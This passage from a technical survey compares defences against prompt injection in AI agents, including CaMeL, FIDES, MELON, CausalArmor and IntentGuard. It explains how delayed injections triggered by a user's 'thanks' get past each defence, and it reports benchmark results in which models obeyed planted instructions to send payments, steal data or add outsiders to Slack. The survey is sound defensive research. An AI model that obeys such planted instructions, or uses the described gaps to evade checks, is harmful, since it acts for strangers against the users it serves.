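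CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) combines this separation with a fixed plan and with labels on individual values. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL with temporal logic, describes how it works:

1. The privileged model receives the user's query and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
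2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs information from an email or document, it calls the quarantined model like a function.
4. The interpreter stores the answer as a variable, with tags that record where the value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny".

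In the schedule example, the program would read the calendar, have the quarantined model format the text, and email the result. An injection in the calendar can alter one variable, and the policy function can check that variable's tags before the email goes out.

The tags are necessary because an agent with a fixed plan can still leak private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses small formal models of such agents. In one example, the agent has no tags, and an injection makes the quarantined model copy the user's private notes into a reply, which the plan then sends. In another, the agent has tags, but its program takes one of two branches depending on the quarantined model's answer. Injected text can make that answer match a secret bit in the notes, so the choice of branch reveals the bit. Tags that track the data but not the program's branches don't detect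 this leak.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo as 67 percent. This figure is second-hand and involves different models and policies from the Microsoft tests, so it doesn't show whether CaMeL is better or worse than Microsoft's design. Part of the loss in completed tasks comes from CaMeL's fixed program. The planner can't choose a different tool after seeing the result of a call, so any branch has to be in the program from the start.

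### FIDES

Costa and colleagues' FIDES system gives the planner more freedom. The planner can open an untrusted variable, but its context then becomes untrusted, which limits the actions it can take from then on.

Each piece of data has a label $\ell$, with 0 for trusted and 1 for untrusted. Anything the model derives from several pieces takes the highest of their labels, so a history of $n$ messages has the label

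$$\ell_{\text{history}} = \max(\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_n)$$

This is $U(t)$ again, computed for each message instead of each turn. Used alone, it gave the poor results in banking and Slack. FIDES does better by keeping untrusted text out of the history. When a tool returns something with a higher label than the history's, the software stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

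Suppose the user asks the assistant to check the three latest emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to create a calendar event. FIDES could do this as follows:

1. The planner requests the emails. The software stores their untrusted parts in variables.
2. The planner asks a quarantined model whether the emails contain a meeting request, and restricts the answer to true or false.
3. The planner opens the answer, which is "true".
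4. The planner asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants. The software stores these in another variable.
5. The planner requests the calendar tool with that variable as the argument, and the software fills in the details.

Step 3 lets a stranger influence the planner, but only by one bit. FIDES adds the type of a value to its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted true or false and reject an untrusted sentence. An attacker could still cause a false meeting to be created, but a true or false value can't carry an instruction to act when the user says "thanks" tomorrow. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their main experiments because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them, so their results provide little evidence of how well this part works.

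A second label records who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both. The software can then let the assistant send a message even after it has read untrusted text, if every recipient was already allowed to read the message's contents.

The results below are for GPT-4o. The first column of numbers shows how many injections succeeded, after the researchers removed cases that AgentDojo had scored incorrectly. The other columns show the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. "Checks" are the policy checks before tool calls.

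| Assistant | Injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| One label for the history, with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES without checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding text in variables prevented most of the injections by itself. The checks stopped the other 21, which had succeeded without them because nothing prevented the planner from opening a variable and then continuing.

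FIDES with checks completed an average of 50 percent of tasks across the four environments, compared with 42 percent for the single label and 84 percent with no defence. Some of this loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes. It mixed up variable names, and in one Slack task it fetched an unneeded list of channels, which made its context untrusted. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES's advantage over the single label grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are now old, and newer ones may well lose fewer tasks to the defence.

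This experiment tested only immediate injections. The zeros are still relevant to delayed injections because the check depends on labels, not on the attacker's wording. An injection that waits for the user's "thanks" would also fail, provided the label is still there when the user says it.

### What the planner sees after its first reply

FIDES tracks enough state to preserve the label across turns. The assistant's reply inherits the label of the context that produced it, and the planner's stored state includes the history and its label, which a new user message can't lower. However, the loop that Costa and colleagues define ends with the first reply and returns only that reply and its label, so a developer building a chat has to carry the rest of the state into the next turn.

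The published algorithm fills in variables when it calls a tool, but not in the final reply. To show the user the mail summary, either the planner has to open the variable, which makes its history untrusted, or the application has to insert the text when it displays the reply. The second option is attractive because the planner's history then contains only the variable's name.

The effect on the three-turn example depends on which version of the reply the application sends back to the planner:

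| What the planner receives with the next message | The attack after "thanks" | The request for the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| The full reply, with its untrusted label | The guardrail blocks it or asks | The guardrail blocks it or asks |
| The full reply, as ordinary trusted text | It can succeed | It goes ahead |
| The name of a variable that holds the summary | The planner never sees the condition | It goes ahead |
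| The user's messages and no replies | The planner never sees the condition | It goes ahead |

The second row shows the old gap, which a developer can introduce without noticing. Costa and colleagues store each message's label in a metadata field. If the application saves the conversation in a format without that field and rebuilds the history from it, the summary is restored as an ordinary assistant message, with no sign that a stranger's email influenced it. The same happens if the software shortens the conversation without labeling the shortened version.

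*CaMeLoT* describes the input to CaMeL's planner as the trusted user query. A chat application that followed this strictly would be in the fourth row. But its planner couldn't interpret a "yes", so the developer would be tempted to add the assistant's replies to the input. If those replies were passed in as trusted text, the planner could read the planted condition and write the attacker's call into its program. The tags might not help, because arguments the planner wrote itself would presumably count as trusted.

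Plan-then-execute without labels is in the second row whenever it uses an ordinary transcript. This conflicts with the principle Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give for the pattern, that an agent's output shouldn't be able to manipulate its future behaviour. The dual LLM pattern is in the third row as long as every later turn refers to the quarantined model's text only by a variable name.

Benchmarks that stop at the first reply can't detect this problem. When Costa and colleagues corrected AgentDojo's count of successful injections, the attacks they removed included some that changed the assistant's text without affecting its tool calls or leaking data. That is reasonable if the conversation is over, but if it continues, a changed reply may be the first half of a delayed attack. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a similar result from AgentDojo runs with FIDES's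 policy and a policy based on where data came from. The attacks that still counted as successful worked through the agent's final text, which the enforcement software did not control.

Tallam and Miller propose scanning each reply for suspicious instructions before anyone sees it. A scanner might catch a repeated condition, but attackers could practise evading it, as they can with other text classifiers. It would also protect users, who may like an action suggested in a summary and then request it themselves. No label will catch that request, because the user really did make it.

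### Fewer requests for approval

The FIDES results count a blocked task as a failure, but a real assistant could ask the user instead. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), most of them at Microsoft, argue that this makes the usual comparison unfair, because it sets an assistant that may never ask for help against an undefended one that may do anything. Many real assistants ask before every consequential action, so they used such an assistant as their baseline and counted how often the user had to approve an action.

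They also built a successor to FIDES called PRUDENTIA. It tells the planner about the labels and policies, so that the planner can avoid opening a variable just before it needs a sensitive tool. The results with o3-mini on AgentDojo were:

| Assistant | Approvals needed on completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| One label for the history | 32.4 | 35.5% |
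| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

Even the single label did better than asking every time, and completed as many tasks. This is a good argument for labels in products that already ask users for approval often. The argument is weaker for an assistant like Gemini in 2025, which turned on boilers without asking, because the label would add interruptions.

With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed fewer approvals than FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 percent against 75.7). On WASP, a benchmark for assistants that use a web browser, PRUDENTIA let no attacks through and needed no approvals. The user tasks were posting a comment and voting for a post, neither of which required the planner to read what strangers had written.

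PRUDENTIA asks the user fewer questions partly because it can ask them to endorse a text instead of approving each action. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each needing a sensitive tool. Once the planner has read the email, an assistant that uses labels would ask for approval ten times. PRUDENTIA can ask the user once to endorse the email. If the user agrees, the software relabels the text as trusted, and all ten actions go ahead.

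Endorsement is risky with delayed injections. If the email also contains a planted condition, the user has approved that too, and the label that would have stopped it in a later turn is gone. To endorse a text safely, the user has to read all of it and notice anything that sounds like an instruction for the assistant. A confirmation for one call at least names the call. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would stop harmful actions, and they leave the design of the dialogs to future work. It would probably be safer to let an endorsement cover only the actions the planner has listed, or to let it expire at the end of the turn. (Here a reset is harmless, because it restores the untrusted label.)

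### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) takes a coarser approach and applies to a whole session. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

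The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property also covers actions that change something without sending data out. An agent that needs all three properties has to start a new session with a fresh context or work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions.

The assistant in the lamp example reads strangers' mail, searches private files and operates a lamp, so it has all three and can't act alone at any point in the session. The user's "thanks" doesn't change this, because a new message doesn't start a new session. The rule is stricter than $U(t)$, which would let the assistant use the lamp freely until it first read an email.

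Meta suggests several ways to make an email assistant follow the rule. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could work in a test environment without real data, which removes B. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C.

An agent may also change its pair of properties during a session. In Meta's example, an agent browses the internet without access to private data, then loses its ability to communicate and gains access to internal systems. Meta calls this a one-way switch. If the user's next message turned communication back on, instructions from a web page read in the first phase could make the agent send out internal data, the same weakness the same-turn block had.

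Evoke Security (2025) objects that human approval shifts the burden to the user. Meta concedes that people may confirm a warning blindly, and that approval doesn't suit agents that run in the background. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests the objection is serious.

The permitted pairs can be dangerous too, depending on what a developer counts as sensitive. An assistant might read calendar invitations and operate a boiler but have no access to private data. If the developer counts the boiler as a sensitive system, the assistant has all three properties and needs supervision. Otherwise, it has only A and C, and the rule allows it to turn on the boiler unsupervised, even if the instruction came from a stranger's invitation.

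Long-term memory creates another loophole unless the developer labels saved notes. An assistant with A and C could read a malicious web page and save a planted instruction as a note. In a new session, with only B and C, it could load the note, open private files and send them out.

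## Testing whether the user's request explains the tool call, 2025–2026

An untrusted label depends on what the assistant has read, so a defence that uses one interrupts a user who wants the lamp on as readily as it stops an attacker. Other defences try to determine what caused the request when the model asks to use a sensitive tool. If the user's message explains the call, it can go ahead even when the context contains many emails from strangers.

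### Three messages before the same call

Suppose the assistant has just summarised a stranger's email. The user sends one more message, and the model requests the tool that opens a window. The user's message could be:

- "Thanks."
- "Open the window."
- "Yes", after the assistant asked whether to open the window.

A check on meaning alone, like the one SafeBreach inferred in Gemini, can easily refuse a tool call that follows "Thanks" because the message contains no request. A call that follows "Open the window" is easy to allow because the message specifies the device and the action, and would mean the same thing at the start of a new conversation.

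When a user replies only "yes", the check has to read the assistant's previous message to learn what the user agreed to. The assistant may have asked its question for a good reason or because of instructions in a stranger's email, and the transcript can look the same either way. A user who answers a clear question has at least agreed to the action. But planted text can also make the assistant treat a "yes" as agreement to something else, as in the attack on Gemini's memory, where the user thought they were only asking to hear more about Einstein. Blocking every tool call that follows a bare "yes" would stop this, but it would leave the assistant little reason to ask questions.

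Most of the methods below remove part of the context and check whether the model still makes the call, rather than judging meaning. The table shows the expected results for a model that obeys any instruction it finds.

| Cause of the call | Without the user's message | Without the untrusted text |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate injection | Call | No call |
| "Open the window" | No call | Call |
| Delayed injection triggered by "thanks" | No call | No call |
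| "Book the meeting in that email" | No call | No call |

Immediate injections and direct requests give opposite results, so they are easy to tell apart. A delayed injection is harder to tell from a legitimate task that uses an email's contents, because both depend on the user's message and the text the model reads. Szczepaniak and colleagues similarly explain that the conditional form adds to the user's request instead of overriding it.

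### MELON: running the model without the request

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, remove the user's request. They reason that a successful injection makes the model's next action depend almost entirely on what its tools returned, so the model should take the same action without the request. MELON (Masked re-Execution and TooL comparisON) does this at each step:

1. The model receives the normal context and proposes its tool calls.
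2. The software builds a second context that contains all the tool results so far. It replaces the user's request with a neutral prompt to summarise the material and follow any instructions in it, and it leaves out the assistant's earlier replies and calls.
3. The model runs on the second context, and the software stores any tool calls it proposes.
4. The software compares each call from the normal run with all the stored calls, and stops the assistant if any pair is too similar.

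For the comparison, the software converts each call to a vector with an embedding model $\phi$, which gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. It raises an alarm for a proposed call $c$ and a stored call $h$ if

$$\frac{\phi(c)\cdot\phi(h)}{|\phi(c)|\,|\phi(h)|} > 0.8$$

The software keeps the calls from earlier steps because the masked run starts the attacker's task immediately, while the normal run may finish the user's task first.

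Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo's 629 attack cases with four wordings of an immediate injection. With GPT-4o, MELON cut the average attack success rate from 16.1 to 0.2 percent, and the rate for the strongest wording from 51.0 to 1.0 percent. The share of harmless tasks the assistant completed also fell, from 80.4 to 68.0 percent. Repeating the user's request after each tool result raised that share to 76.3 percent, with an attack success rate of 0.3 percent.

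MELON flagged nine of the 97 harmless tasks, a false-positive rate of 9.3 percent. The researchers argue that these alarms were justified because the user had told the assistant to follow outside instructions without checking them. In one of these tasks, the user asked the assistant to pay a bill stored in a file. Someone who makes that request probably expects the assistant to pay the bill, although an attacker could have altered it.

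Each of these tests used a single user request, and none included a delayed injection. In the "thanks" case, the masked run would contain the email and its planted condition but not the user's "thanks". If the model followed the condition literally, it would make no call, and MELON would have nothing to match against the real call. A model that applied the condition less strictly might open the window anyway, since the neutral prompt tells it to follow instructions. MELON would then catch the attack for the same reason it flagged the bill.

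If the application clears old tool results, the planted text may survive only in an earlier assistant reply. MELON leaves replies out of the masked run, so that run can't reproduce the call. A developer could add the replies, but the outcome would still depend on whether the model made the call without the trigger.

The researchers also offer a mathematical guarantee for a version that averages the results of $n$ masked runs, each with a different neutral prompt. If the average similarity under attack, $\mu_V$, is above the alarm threshold $\theta$, the chance of missing an attack is at most

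$$e^{-2n(\mu_V-\theta)^2}$$

The guarantee assumes that errors are independent across runs, which is doubtful when the same model reads the same email each time. A delayed injection may also violate the condition $\mu_V > \theta$. If the trigger is missing from every masked run, the average similarity will be low, and more runs will make a miss more certain. The paper's example uses 100 masked runs, which would take a lot of computation at every step.

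They also examined 66 attacks that got past MELON on the three models they tested. In 48 of them, the attacker's goal was to change what the assistant told the user, which MELON missed because it checks only tool calls. It would also miss a planted question meant to get the user to say "yes" in the next turn.

### CausalArmor: comparing the influence of each text

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, compare the user's request with the untrusted text directly. They measure how much less likely the model would be to make the call if each were missing. For a call $Y$, a context $C$ and a piece of that context $X$, the influence of $X$ is

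$$\Delta_X(Y) = \frac{\log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)}{|Y|}$$

where $C \setminus X$ is the context without $X$, and $|Y|$ is the length of the call in tokens. The defence works as follows:

1. The model requests a sensitive tool. The software lets all other calls through unchecked.
2. The software calculates the influence of the user's request, $\Delta_U$, and of each tool result, $\Delta_S$. A small open model calculates the probabilities, because most commercial services don't provide them.
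3. The software flags a tool result if $\Delta_S > \Delta_U - \tau$. The default margin $\tau$ is 0, which flags any tool result with more influence than the user. A larger margin flags more.
4. If it flags anything, another language model removes the instructions from the flagged text. The software also replaces everything the assistant wrote after that text with a placeholder, and the main model chooses its action again.

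The researchers ran CausalArmor and MELON on AgentDojo. The results below are for the benchmark's standard attack.

| Model and defence | Harmless tasks completed | Time on harmless tasks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no defence | 53.6% | 1.00 | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MELON | 49.5% | 2.21 | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, CausalArmor | 56.3% | 1.30 | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no defence | 89.4% | 1.00 | 2.3% |
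| Claude Sonnet 4, MELON | 74.3% | 2.31 | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, CausalArmor | 82.5% | 1.27 | 0.0% |

CausalArmor stopped about as many attacks as MELON and took much less time. Zhu and colleagues had expected MELON to double the cost of model calls but add little delay, because its two runs can happen in parallel. Kim and colleagues measured a longer delay, although they were testing a competitor's method. With Claude Sonnet 4, CausalArmor lowered the share of harmless tasks the assistant completed by seven percentage points compared with no defence.

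To see how CausalArmor would handle the three messages, suppose the model opens the window with probability 0.9 given the full context, and with probability 0.009 if something it needs is missing. The difference in logarithms is then about 4.6. (Dividing by the length of the call doesn't change which influence is larger.)

| Cause of the call | $\Delta_U$ | $\Delta_S$ | Decision at $\tau=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
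| Immediate injection | 0 | 4.6 | Flag the email |
| "Open the window" | 4.6 | 0 | Allow |
| "Thanks", with the condition only in the email | 4.6 | 4.6 | Allow, because of a tie |
| "Thanks", with the condition in the email and the assistant's reply | 4.6 | 0 | Allow |
| "Yes" to a question in the assistant's reply | 4.6 | 0 | Allow |

A slightly larger margin would flag the tie. But if the reply repeats the condition, removing the email makes no difference, since the model can still read the condition in the reply. The scores are then identical to those for "Open the window", and no margin can separate the two cases. The scores for "yes" are also the same whether the assistant asked the question on its own initiative or because of the email.

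The obvious fix is to treat the assistant's replies as untrusted once it has read a stranger's text, and to remove them together with the email. The "thanks" case would then be a tie again, and a small margin would flag it. But a genuine "yes" to the assistant's question would also be a tie and get flagged, because the call depends on the question as well as the answer.

The algorithm has another gap in long conversations, because it runs a sensitive call unchecked if the context contains no tool results. An application that cleared old emails from the context would therefore turn the defence off, even though the assistant's summary of them remained.

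In one of the researchers' examples, a user asked an assistant to follow a landlord's notice into which an attacker had inserted a demand for a payment. The software removed the demand from the notice, but the assistant had already accepted it in its reasoning and sent the money a few steps later. Replacing the assistant's text with a placeholder prevents this. Without that step, the average attack success rate rose from 0.3 to 1.75 percent. The same step would delete a planted condition from an earlier reply, but only if the software had flagged the email.

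CausalArmor is the only one of these methods tested in conversations with several user messages. Kim and colleagues used 115 online shopping tasks from DoomArena, a security benchmark, with one language model playing the customer and another the attacker. The attacker could read the conversation and rewrite the product catalogue while the conversation continued. With Gemini 3 Pro, CausalArmor reduced the attack success rate from 88.9 to 3.7 percent, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell only from 73.6 to 71.0 percent. Kim and colleagues left MELON out of this test because they consider it unsuitable for conversations.

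This is good evidence of protection against an attacker who adapts during a chat, but the researchers did not separately test injections that wait for the user's next message. They also argue that an attack spread over several texts will still depend on one decisive piece of untrusted text, which CausalArmor can detect. That argument is weaker for delayed injections, because the decisive text may be the user's own "thanks".

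### Intent analysis: asking the model what it is following

Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, don't remove anything at first. Their system, IntentGuard, makes a reasoning model list the instructions it intends to follow, and then searches the context for the source of each one:

1. The software writes the opening of the model's reasoning, so that the model begins by listing its instructions.
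2. When the model tries to finish reasoning, the software makes it revise the list.
3. The software compares each instruction on either list with short passages from the whole context, and marks every passage that shares enough words with it.
4. If a marked passage is in untrusted data, the software either asks the user for confirmation, or hides the passage and runs the model again.

The model also receives an example in which another model switches to following an injected instruction and records this in its revised list.

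The researchers tested the version that hides suspicious passages. In the hardest attack on AgentDojo, a language model kept rewriting the injection to get past the defence. IntentGuard reduced the attack success rate from 72 to 9 percent with Qwen3-32B, an open model. On Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, it reduced the rate from 100 to 8.5 percent. The defence adds little overhead because the model makes the list in the same run as its answer, and the search takes about a tenth of a second.

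IntentGuard raised no false alarms in any test. This is surprising because AgentDojo contains tasks in which the user asks the assistant to work through a to-do list on a website. These tasks triggered MELON, and Kang and colleagues would count the items on such a list as malicious unless the user had marked the website as trusted. Perhaps the models listed only the user's general request, not the individual items. If so, they might also leave out an attacker's instruction that they took to be part of the user's request.

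The researchers' own check gives some reason to worry about this. They compared the lists with what the assistant did under the same attack. The assistant listed and carried out 19.3 percent of all instructions from users and attackers, and carried out another 10.9 percent without listing them. More than a third of the instructions it carried out were therefore missing from its lists.

Kang and colleagues did not test conversations with several user messages. In principle, though, IntentGuard has an advantage over CausalArmor, which is misled when an earlier reply repeats a planted condition. If the model lists the condition, IntentGuard's search will find matching text in both the reply and the original email, and the match in the email is enough to trigger an alert because the email is untrusted data.

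The same search could distinguish a genuine question from a planted one, since only the planted question would have matching text in the email. This would work only if the email was still in the context and the assistant had kept most of the planted question's wording. The model's list would also have to be accurate, but after a "yes" the model may list only the user's agreement, especially if it has mistaken the attacker's text for the user's, as models did in the study by Ye and colleagues.

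If the application has removed the email, the software can find the condition only in the assistant's reply, and it will raise an alarm only if the developer has labelled that reply as untrusted. The method also requires control over the model's reasoning text, which a developer using a commercial model may not have.

### Running the session without outside data

Nassi and colleagues propose a simpler method, A/B testing, which compares the real session with a simulated one that leaves out the untrusted text instead of the user's request. Removing the untrusted text is more useful against a delayed injection. If the user says "thanks" and the model opens the window in the real session but not in the simulation, the software asks the user whether to proceed. If the user says "Open the window", the model makes the same call in both sessions, so the call goes ahead without confirmation.

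The simulation has to remove the assistant's earlier replies as well as the email, because a reply that repeats the email's condition will produce the same call in both runs. One way is to replay the whole conversation without the email, so that the assistant writes new replies. Users may then have to confirm something they have already agreed to, which is annoying but does little harm. For example, if a friend's email suggests lunch and the assistant offers to add it to the calendar, the assistant won't make that offer in the replay, so the user's "yes" won't lead to a call there.

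The proposal is untested. Judging by the AgentDojo tasks that Costa and colleagues sorted, it would interrupt people much less often in office work than in banking or Slack. The actual rates would probably be higher than their figures, because an address or date in a tool call can depend on an email even if the choice of tool doesn't.

The software should also compare only the tool calls, since a summary of an email will always differ from a reply written without the email. The simulated run must not carry out any actions, or the assistant might send a message twice. Each comparison would need at least one more run of the model, and more if the software replayed the whole conversation, so it makes sense to do the comparison only before sensitive calls.

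### Calls that fit the user's task

Another approach, the task-alignment check, does judge meaning. It tests whether a proposed call serves the user's task, regardless of what caused the call. Task Shield, one such defence, blocks calls it classifies as unrelated to the task. It should block a window command after "thanks" and allow one after "Open the window". If the user says "yes", it has to infer the task from the assistant's question, which brings back the original problem.

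*Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, August 2026) reported that Task Shield made injections much less successful on all four models tested, but some still got through, and in most of those cases the assistant's final reply didn't mention the unwanted action. The tests ended with the first reply, and the researchers note that users might discover an attack later in a longer conversation. Until then, they have no reason to hesitate before typing "thanks" or "yes".

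Triggers that overlap with a real task are even harder to detect. Suppose a malicious email contains an instruction to use a false address when the user asks the assistant to email a report to their accountant. The resulting call serves the user's task, but the recipient is wrong. CausalArmor compares how much the user's request and the malicious email each influence the whole call, so the request could outweigh the email even though the email supplied the address.

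Comparing runs with and without the email would show that the address came from the email. However, the accountant's real address might also be in an email, so the comparison can't be used to determine which address is right. The assistant would have to check the address against the user's contacts, or show the user the address and where it came from.

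## How often delayed instructions succeed, September 2026

Rehberger's tests and the calendar study showed that delayed injections could work on real products, but neither recorded how often they failed. Szczepaniak and colleagues, a group at Tel Aviv University that includes Nassi, measured this by comparing delayed and immediate versions of the same attacks. Their preprint hasn't been peer reviewed.

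### One attack in two wordings

The researchers built 896 pairs of planted instructions. Both instructions in a pair call for the same harmful action, such as forwarding the user's mail to a stranger, and appear in the same document. One calls for the action immediately, and the other only after the user says a certain thing. A program assembled the wording from lists of phrases, so nobody tailored it to a particular model.

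The tests ran in AgentDojo, to which Szczepaniak and colleagues added a second turn:

1. The user asks for something harmless, such as a summary of their mail, and the assistant fetches a document that contains the planted instruction.
2. The assistant finishes the task and replies. An immediate injection should have acted by this point.
3. The user sends a second message that contains the trigger, such as "thanks". This message is the same for both instructions in a pair.
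4. The assistant replies again, and may call more tools first.

An attack succeeded if, in either turn, the model called a tool that served the harmful goal and the call ran in the test environment. If the goal was financial fraud, for example, the model had to send a payment, schedule one or change a scheduled one. Merely claiming to have done so didn't count.

The call's arguments had to be in the right format, but the paper doesn't mention a check that the money went to the attacker, so the researchers could in principle have counted a harmless payment as an attack. The immediate injections are good evidence against this. No model sent a payment after the user said "thanks" in those conversations, as some would have if models often did so for innocent reasons.

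Some of the calls counted as successful attacks may have done no harm. The researchers also recorded whether anything in the simulated accounts changed. They expected more changes than successful attacks, because harmless calls change things too, but found fewer for five of the seven models. With Grok-4.20, for instance, attacks succeeded in 34.2 percent of conversations, but something changed in only 30.4 percent. At least one in nine of Grok's successful calls therefore seems to have had no effect, perhaps because the tool couldn't find the file or booking that the model named.

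### Results for seven models

The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The last two columns show when the delayed ones acted. A few acted in both turns, so these columns can add up to more than the total.

| Model | Immediate | Delayed | Delayed, turn 1 | Delayed, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 0.0 | 34.2 | 0.3 | 33.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.1 | 26.1 | 0.0 | 26.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0 | 19.4 | 2.6 | 17.1 |
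| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 13.1 | 0.2 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Mean | 2.4 | 16.5 | 1.9 | 15.3 |

Delayed instructions did better on every model. Even the small difference for the Qwen models is unlikely to be chance. Each of them carried out 19 of the 896 delayed instructions and none of the immediate ones. If the wording made no difference, each of those 19 pairs would have been equally likely to go either way, and the probability of all 19 going the same way would be

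$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{19}\approx 0.000004$$

(The pairs reuse phrases and documents, so they aren't fully independent and the true probability is somewhat higher.)

Most of the 2.4 percent average for immediate injections comes from Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model. Without it, the averages are 0.5 percent for immediate injections and 16.2 percent for delayed ones.

In tests by Szczepaniak and colleagues, a model's resistance to immediate injections was a poor guide to its resistance to delayed ones. Five of the seven models refused practically every immediate injection, but delayed injections succeeded against these five at rates from 2.1 to 34.2 percent. The Qwen models resisted both kinds, and often told the user that the planted text looked like phishing. Szczepaniak and colleagues conclude that delay matters most for capable models with good safety training, because these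 models refuse immediate injections, but this claim is stronger than their results support.

### What the second turn explains

The extra turn gives the model another chance to make a mistake, but that alone does not explain why delayed injections do better. The immediate injections also had two turns, and their text was still in the conversation when the user said "thanks", yet none of them made any model call the harmful tool in the second turn.

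The results also help separate the guardrail's error from the model's in Rehberger's first attack. The assistants in this experiment had no guardrail that reset with each message, so the gap between the two columns comes entirely from the models. Even if a company fixed the same-turn block perfectly, its model would still be more likely to follow a delayed injected instruction than an immediate one.

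Llama-3.1-8B is an exception. In more than half of the successful delayed attacks on it, the model called the harmful tool in the first turn, before the user had said the trigger. It seems to follow planted instructions whether or not their condition has been met, so the delay gives an attacker little advantage.

The experiment doesn't show whether the other models failed because of the wait or because of the conditional wording, since the two instructions in each pair differ in both respects. A third version could have tested the wording alone by using a condition that the user had already met in the first message, such as asking for a summary. If models obeyed that version at once, the conditional wording would explain most of the failures, and a developer could train against it with single-turn examples. If they refused it, the developer would need training conversations in which the user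 sends another message.

### Why "thanks" is a good trigger

The triggers fell into three families. Closings are phrases such as "thanks" and "bye". Agentic triggers are requests to do a task, such as summarising emails. Meta references appear to cover conditions about the message itself, such as whether it contains a number. The table gives the percentage of delayed injections that succeeded with each family.

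| Model | Meta | Agentic | Closings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 2.3 | 19.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.0 | 20.6 | 40.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.3 | 13.5 | 31.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1 | 15.6 | 24.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Mean | 2.2 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

The headline success rate of 16.5 percent therefore depends on the mix of triggers. The overall rates imply that closings made up only about 43 percent of the pairs. An attacker who used only closings would have succeeded 26.7 percent of the time on average, and 59.6 percent against Grok-4.20.

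These results may be due to "thanks" giving the model nothing else to do. If the user asks for a summary instead, the model works on that and may never return to the planted instruction. After "thanks", the planted instruction is the only thing in the conversation that calls for a tool. No experiment in the paper by Szczepaniak and colleagues tests this explanation. They point out that people pay little attention at the end of a conversation, which makes closings useful to an attacker, but inattention can't explain these results because the test had no human user.

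If that is the reason, the most effective triggers are also the easiest for a check like Gemini's to reject. An attacker facing such a check would have to use a task as the trigger, which cut the average success rate on these models by more than half.

The test also supplied the trigger every time. In real use, some people close the window without a word. If a share $q$ of users say the trigger, and the model acts only when they do, an attack succeeds with probability

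$$P(\text{success}) = q \times P(\text{tool call} \mid \text{trigger})$$

If half of users thank the assistant, the success rate for Grok-4.20 with closings drops from about 60 to about 30 percent. An attacker would still prefer that to an immediate injection, which never worked on Grok.

### Which harmful actions the models took

The 896 pairs covered nine harmful goals, with about 100 pairs for each. Grok-4.20 and GPT-4.1 carried out some attacks for all nine. Grok did so most often for "resource abuse", meaning an unwanted hotel, restaurant or car booking (64 percent), and less often for stealing data (22 percent) or deleting emails and files (16 percent). Llama-3.1-70B never booked or deleted anything, but in 75 percent of cases it let an outsider into a Slack channel or workspace. Almost all of the Qwen models' failures also involved letting an outsider into Slack.

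It is hard to say how much of this is due to the goals themselves. Each goal belonged to one simulated environment, and each environment put the planted text in a different kind of document, such as a web page in Slack, a bank transaction, or a hotel review. A model that often makes bookings and seldom forwards mail may simply be more likely to follow instructions in hotel reviews than in emails.

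### A model trained to ignore injections

Meta-SecAlign-70B is a version of Llama-3.3-70B with extra training against prompt injection. The training uses pairs of answers to a text containing an injection, making the answer that ignores the injection more likely and the one that obeys it less likely. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested the model on a different and larger set of 2,002 pairs.

| Model | Immediate | Delayed, turn 1 | Delayed, turn 2 | Delayed, either turn |
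|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7% | 12.0% | 17.1% | 27.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.8% | 11.8% |

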